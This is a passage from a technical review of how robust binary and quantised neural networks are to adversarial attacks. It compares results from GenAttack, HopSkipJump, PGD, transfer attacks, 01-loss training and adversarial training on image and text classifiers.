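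The two BNN types also did well under GenAttack, a black-box attack that evolves altered images over many generations until the network predicts a chosen class. In a test on ImageNet, 200 generations reduced accuracy to 16.4% for the full-precision ResNet-18 and 13.1% for XNOR-Net, a BNN. The attack produced the chosen class 14.5% of the time on the full-precision network and 0.6% on XNOR-Net. A comparison based only on targeted success would therefore make XNOR-Net look far more robust, even though it was slightly less accurate under attack.

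Network size may explain part of the disagreement with ARBiBench on CIFAR-10. The full-precision ResNet-20 takes up 1.07 MB, about a fortieth the size of the ImageNet version of ResNet-18. Zhao and colleagues found that making a network much narrower favours the BNN, so BNNs might have an advantage in small networks that disappears in larger ones. The XNOR-Net version of ResNet-20 was also almost 10 points less accurate than the original on unaltered images, while the BNNs in ARBiBench lost only 2 to 3.5 points.

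### Tests from 2024 to 2026

*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, from Fraunhofer, is the recent test most relevant to binary networks. It covers networks with 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 bits for both weights and activations, trained with DoReFa on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the first and last layers kept in full precision. The Carlini-Wagner and Boundary attacks often succeeded even on networks with very few bits, but they generally needed larger changes to the image than on full-precision networks. The paper interprets this as a degree of robustness. However, the distance at which an attack succeeds is only an upper limit on the minimum distortion needed, so the larger changes could also mean that the attacks search less efficiently on quantised networks.

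Two studies from 2026 looked only at 8-bit networks, which have 256 levels for each value and much smaller jumps than a BNN. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, set their own attack on CIFAR-10 networks for small devices beside published results for the same designs. The table shows the accuracy left:

| Attack | 8-bit network | Full precision |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO, which estimates gradients from scores | 87.5% | 24.7% |
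| Square, L∞ | 82.3% | 6.1% |
| Boundary | 6.5% | 7.7% |
| PGD on a substitute network, transferred | 38.0% | 40.2% |

The first two attacks may make quantisation look like a stronger defence than it is. ZOO left the 8-bit network's accuracy unchanged and made no measurable change to the images. It estimates the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores, and rounding can erase the small differences between them. The transferred attack avoids this problem because the attacker computes the gradients on a full-precision substitute trained on 50,000 of the target's outputs. It worked about equally well on the 8-bit network and the original. Huckelberry and colleagues describe their attack as exploiting a weakness specific to quantised hardware, but the similar results suggest that the 8-bit network was about as vulnerable as the original, and that it was only harder to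 search for adversarial examples.

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, reached a similar result for networks that classify recordings of brain activity. Under 20 steps of PGD with five random restarts, their full-precision network was 22.8% accurate and the two 8-bit versions were 22.6% and 22.5% accurate. Examples made at one precision were almost as effective at the other, and the gradients at the two precisions pointed in nearly the same direction (cosine of at least 0.996). Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found poor transfer between BNNs and full-precision networks on ImageNet. Rounding to 8 bits seems to leave the decision boundary almost unchanged, so results for 8-bit networks don't show how vulnerable a BNN is.

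## How much of the weakness comes from training

BNNs differ from full-precision networks in how they learn as well as how they compute. A BNN usually learns from the straight-through estimator's substitute gradient, and its binary weights can change only by flipping. If this leaves the decision boundary in a poor place, better training could make BNNs harder to fool without changing their arithmetic. Training clearly matters to some extent, since the ranking of Zhao and colleagues' two networks on ImageNet-10 depended on the number of training images. To find out how much, researchers have trained sign-activation networks without gradients and binary-weight networks on adversarial examples.

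### Training by counting errors

Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020), in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models*, trained networks with sign activations on the 01 loss, which is the share of training images that the network gets wrong. If the labels y are +1 and −1 and the network's output is f(x), the loss over n images is

(1/2n)·Σ (1 − sign(y·f(x))).

A correctly classified image adds 0 to the sum and a misclassified one adds 2, so dividing by 2n gives the error rate. The loss stays constant until a change in the weights moves some image across the decision boundary, so it has no useful gradient. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard even for a single unit, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

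Xue and colleagues used stochastic coordinate descent, a form of trial and error that starts from random weights. In each round, the program draws 75% of the training images from each class and picks a random set of the weights leading into one unit (128 weights on CIFAR-10). It tries changing each of these weights on its own by 0.17, finds the best threshold it can for each version of the unit, and keeps the single change that removes the most errors. It does this for the output unit and then for one randomly chosen hidden unit. After 1,000 rounds, it returns the weights that made the fewest errors on the full training set.

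The networks had one hidden layer of 20 units and real-valued weights, so they were not BNNs. Because each random start leads to a different solution, Xue and colleagues trained 32 copies and took a majority vote. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, voting raised accuracy from 34.3% to 46.4%, close to the 47.4% that 32 networks with sigmoid activations, which rise smoothly from 0 to 1, reached.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

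If sign activations themselves bring the boundary closer to the images, a sign network should be about equally easy to fool however it was trained. If the substitute gradient is the cause, one trained on the 01 loss should take larger changes to fool. An early experiment by the same group suggested that the training was the cause. On one pair of CIFAR-10 classes, the 01-loss network took larger changes to fool than either a BNN or a sigmoid network, with and without noise added to the training images. But the BNN also had binary weights, so the training method wasn't the only difference.

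Xue (2021), in *Gradient free sign activation zero one loss neural networks*, ran a broader test that makes the claim look weaker. He used all 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and took a majority vote of eight networks in each case. For each pair, he picked 100 images that every kind of network classified correctly and measured the median L2 change that fooled each one. He used the Boundary attack and HopSkipJump, another attack that sees only labels but needs far fewer queries. The table gives the averages over the 45 pairs for networks with a single hidden layer:

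| Activation | Loss | Training | HopSkipJump | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Cross-entropy | Gradient descent | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| Sign | Cross-entropy | Substitute gradient | 0.98 | 3.14 |
| Sign | 01 loss | Coordinate descent | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| ReLU | Cross-entropy | Coordinate descent | 0.60 | 1.89 |

Xue found no significant difference between the two kinds of sign network under HopSkipJump (p = 0.34). The 01-loss network needed the larger change in 28 of the 45 pairs of classes, and five of the six pairs where its margin was largest included aeroplanes. The order was reversed under the Boundary attack. Neither result gives much evidence that the substitute gradient causes a BNN's weakness.

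The two ReLU networks provide better evidence that training matters. They had the same architecture and loss, but in all 45 pairs the HopSkipJump attack fooled the one trained by coordinate descent with smaller changes to the image, a third smaller on average. Replacing ReLU with sign activations and training with a substitute gradient made a much smaller difference. Training without gradients can therefore make a network easier to fool, even when its accuracy on unaltered images is similar.

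These distances are upper limits on the minimum distortion and can be far above it. The Boundary attack's distances were two to three times HopSkipJump's. Xue also tested convolutional networks, where HopSkipJump's average distance was 1.29 for ReLU, 5.19 for sign activations trained with a substitute gradient, and 4.79 for sign activations trained on the 01 loss, partly with backpropagation. PGD found closer adversarial examples on the same networks that HopSkipJump had missed, so these averages are not good evidence of a large advantage for sign activations.

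With an L∞ budget of 16/255, PGD could change a CIFAR-10 image by at most 3.48 in L2 distance. Under this attack, the sign network trained with a substitute gradient had at most 21.5% accuracy on any pair, so well over half of the images had an adversarial example within 3.48. HopSkipJump's median distance was still above 3.48 in 43 of the 45 pairs. Much of the apparent advantage therefore came from HopSkipJump failing to find closer adversarial examples. Xue notes that more queries might have brought the distances closer together.

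### Networks that fail in different ways

*Accuracy of white box and black box adversarial attacks* (2023) reports that the 01-loss ensemble kept 31% accuracy under white-box PGD attack on the 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, while the other three kinds of network in the table fell to near 0%. The paper attributes the difference to the 01 loss, because the ReLU network trained by coordinate descent was among those that fell. But that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because PGD can use the ReLU network's exact gradient, while it needs a substitute for the gradient of the 01-loss network's sign activations. A network with sign activations trained by coordinate descent on cross-entropy would have been a better control.

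Individual 01-loss networks were not robust. On birds against deer, Xue attacked each of the eight networks separately and then tested the resulting images on the other seven:

| Training | Accuracy of the attacked network | Accuracy of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, cross-entropy, gradient descent | 0.05–0.95% | 0.05–6% |
| Sign, 01 loss, coordinate descent | 0–0.4% | 53–71% |

The full 01-loss ensemble classified 66.65% of unaltered images from this pair correctly, so an attack on one of its members had little effect on most of the others. An attacker has to find a single change that fools several networks with different boundaries. That change may need to be larger, or it may only be harder to find. Either way, the benefit comes from combining networks that make different mistakes. Most BNNs in the benchmarks were single networks, and these results don't suggest that training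 one of them on the 01 loss would make it robust.

The 31% may also overestimate the ensemble's robustness. HopSkipJump fooled the 01-loss ensembles with a median L2 change of about 1.05. Spread evenly over the image, that would average 0.019 per value, less than a third of PGD's budget of 16/255. HopSkipJump could change individual values by more than that budget, so the comparison gives reason to suspect, but doesn't prove, that PGD missed adversarial examples.

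The 2020 white-box attack on 01-loss networks was weaker still. It took each of the 20 hidden units in turn, moved the image by the full budget in the direction most likely to flip that unit, and stopped if the label changed. It didn't search for a change that would flip several units together. When the task was to tell aeroplanes from cars, a single 01-loss network kept 66.9% accuracy under this attack, but only 63.7% on examples transferred from a sigmoid network. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their attack may not be the most powerful.

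*Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks* (Xue and Roshan, 2024) raises similar doubts with a test on text. TextFooler replaces important words with similar ones until the classifier changes its answer. On film reviews, it reduced an ensemble of sigmoid networks to 0% accuracy, an ensemble of BNNs to 21.5% and an ensemble trained on the 01 loss to 51%. TextFooler chooses words using output probabilities, but eight voting networks can produce only nine vote shares, so many replacements leave the share unchanged. Xue and Roshan give this as one reason why the attack failed.

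The design of the network affected the result at least as much as the training loss did, and neither the loss nor coarse votes can be the whole explanation. A convolutional version that also used the 01 loss and eight votes kept only 0.2%, about the same as the 0.3% for an ordinary convolutional network. When Xue and Roshan changed how the 01-loss version combined the outputs for different parts of the review, it kept 67.9%, but the same change raised the ordinary network only to 8.5%.

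### Transfer and outliers

In *Defending against substitute model black box adversarial attacks with the 01 loss*, also from 2020, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) attacked 01-loss and sigmoid networks through a substitute. The substitute had two hidden layers of 200 sigmoid units and learned to copy the target's labels over 20 rounds. The attacker then ran FGSM on the substitute and tried the results on the target. Each task had two classes, and each target was a vote of 32 networks:

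| Images | 01 loss | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 66.2% | 63.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 19.3% |
| STL-10, larger photographs | 60.5% | 14.9% |
| ImageNet | 57% | 27.6% |
| Traffic signs | 34.6% | 24% |
| Faces | 37.1% | 1.9% |

The substitute was a sigmoid network, so we would expect its adversarial examples to work better on sigmoid targets. The results show that the 01-loss networks had different boundaries, but not that these boundaries were farther from the images. Xue and colleagues say there is no evidence that the networks would resist attacks that search along the boundary directly.

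An attacker couldn't simply switch to a 01-loss substitute. When Xue and colleagues tried a linear one on CIFAR-10, its adversarial examples hardly affected any target, even another linear 01-loss classifier trained from the same random seed. The substitute agreed with its targets on most unaltered images but much less often on adversarial ones. Many different sets of weights give about the same number of errors, so two 01-loss classifiers can agree on the test images while their boundaries face different directions.

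Xue and colleagues explain the difference between 01-loss and ordinary networks by outliers, which are training images that lie far on the wrong side of the boundary. An ordinary loss penalises such an image more heavily the farther away it is. The hinge loss used in support vector machines, for example, is

max(0, 1 − y·f(x)).

Suppose one boundary misclassifies a single outlier with y·f(x) = −4, and another misclassifies two images, each with y·f(x) = −0.5. The hinge loss on the errors is 5 for the first boundary and 1.5 + 1.5 = 3 for the second, so hinge training favours the second. Training with the 01 loss favours the first, because that loss counts errors regardless of how far away the outlier is. When the two boundaries have different orientations, a change that moves an image across one may not move it across the other.

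This would explain why adversarial examples transferred better on MNIST, which has few misclassified images, than on CIFAR-10. Examples made on a support vector machine reduced a linear 01-loss classifier's accuracy to 8.1% on MNIST and 41.3% on CIFAR-10. But the perturbation budget was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.0625 on CIFAR-10, so the larger perturbations on MNIST may account for some of the difference.

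MNIST pixels are also mostly close to 0 or 1, which could affect transfer. To test this, Xue and colleagues rounded every CIFAR-10 pixel value to 0 or 1. The linear 01-loss classifier's accuracy on the transferred examples rose from 41.3% to 73.9%, so rounding did not increase transfer. They conclude that outliers are the more likely cause. Removing the outliers from the training data and measuring transfer again would test that explanation directly.

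When the pixels were rounded, the two classifiers' boundaries also differed in their distance from the images. With the same budget, a white-box attack reduced the support vector machine's accuracy to 0% but left the linear 01-loss classifier with 62.4%. This attack is the best possible one against a linear classifier under an L∞ budget, so the 62.4% can't come from a failed search. Training can therefore move a boundary well away from the images without changing the form of the classifier. On the original pixels, though, the 01-loss classifier kept only 0.8% accuracy, so the advantage didn't extend to ordinary photographs.

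### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is a more direct way to move the boundary away from the images. For each batch of training images, the program first attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. It is looking for the weights that minimise the average of

max L(x + δ, y),

where L is the loss and the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget. In practice, a few steps of PGD stand in for the maximum. If gradient masking makes PGD fail, the network trains on weak examples and may learn little about the ones that would fool it.

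Binary weights respond slowly to adversarial training once their real-valued copies have settled far from zero. If a copy is at 0.8 and each update moves it by 0.01, with 55% of updates moving it down and the rest up, the binary weight takes about 800 updates to flip. A full-precision weight begins to adjust after the first update. The delay is a bigger problem than in ordinary training because the attacks change along with the network, so the direction of the updates may change before the weight flips. This suggests starting adversarial training early, while many copies are still close to zero, instead of adding it to a finished BNN.

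Gupta and Ajanthan compared adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one in full precision and three with binary weights and ordinary activations. Under the strongest attack they list for each network, the full-precision network kept 47.17% accuracy and the binary-weight networks kept between 39.34% and 42.14%. With ordinary training, rescaled PGD reduced the accuracy of both kinds to about 0%. Networks with binary weights can therefore be trained to resist attacks, but these were 5 to 8 percentage points less accurate under attack than the full-precision network.

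Some of that gap may come from lower capacity. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images, and binary weights reduce the number of functions a network can represent. The binary-weight networks may also have been less accurate before the attack, in which case part of the gap would be ordinary error. A wider binary-weight network with the same accuracy on unaltered images would be a fairer comparison.

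The result doesn't cover networks with binary activations, where both the attack and the training need a substitute gradient. The closest evidence for those networks is Jia and Rinard's exact comparison. Their small, adversarially trained BNNs usually did worse than full-precision networks, but the two kinds of network also differed in ways other than binarisation. Lin and colleagues' tests of Defensive Quantization with adversarial training don't help here, because their networks had full-precision weights.

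Recent work on training BNNs, such as *SURGE* (2026), has raised their accuracy on unaltered images, but higher accuracy doesn't by itself make them more robust. No study from 2024 to 2026 seems to have used a strong attack to compare adversarially trained networks with both binary weights and binary activations to equally accurate full-precision ones, so there is no good evidence that the gap in robustness has closed.
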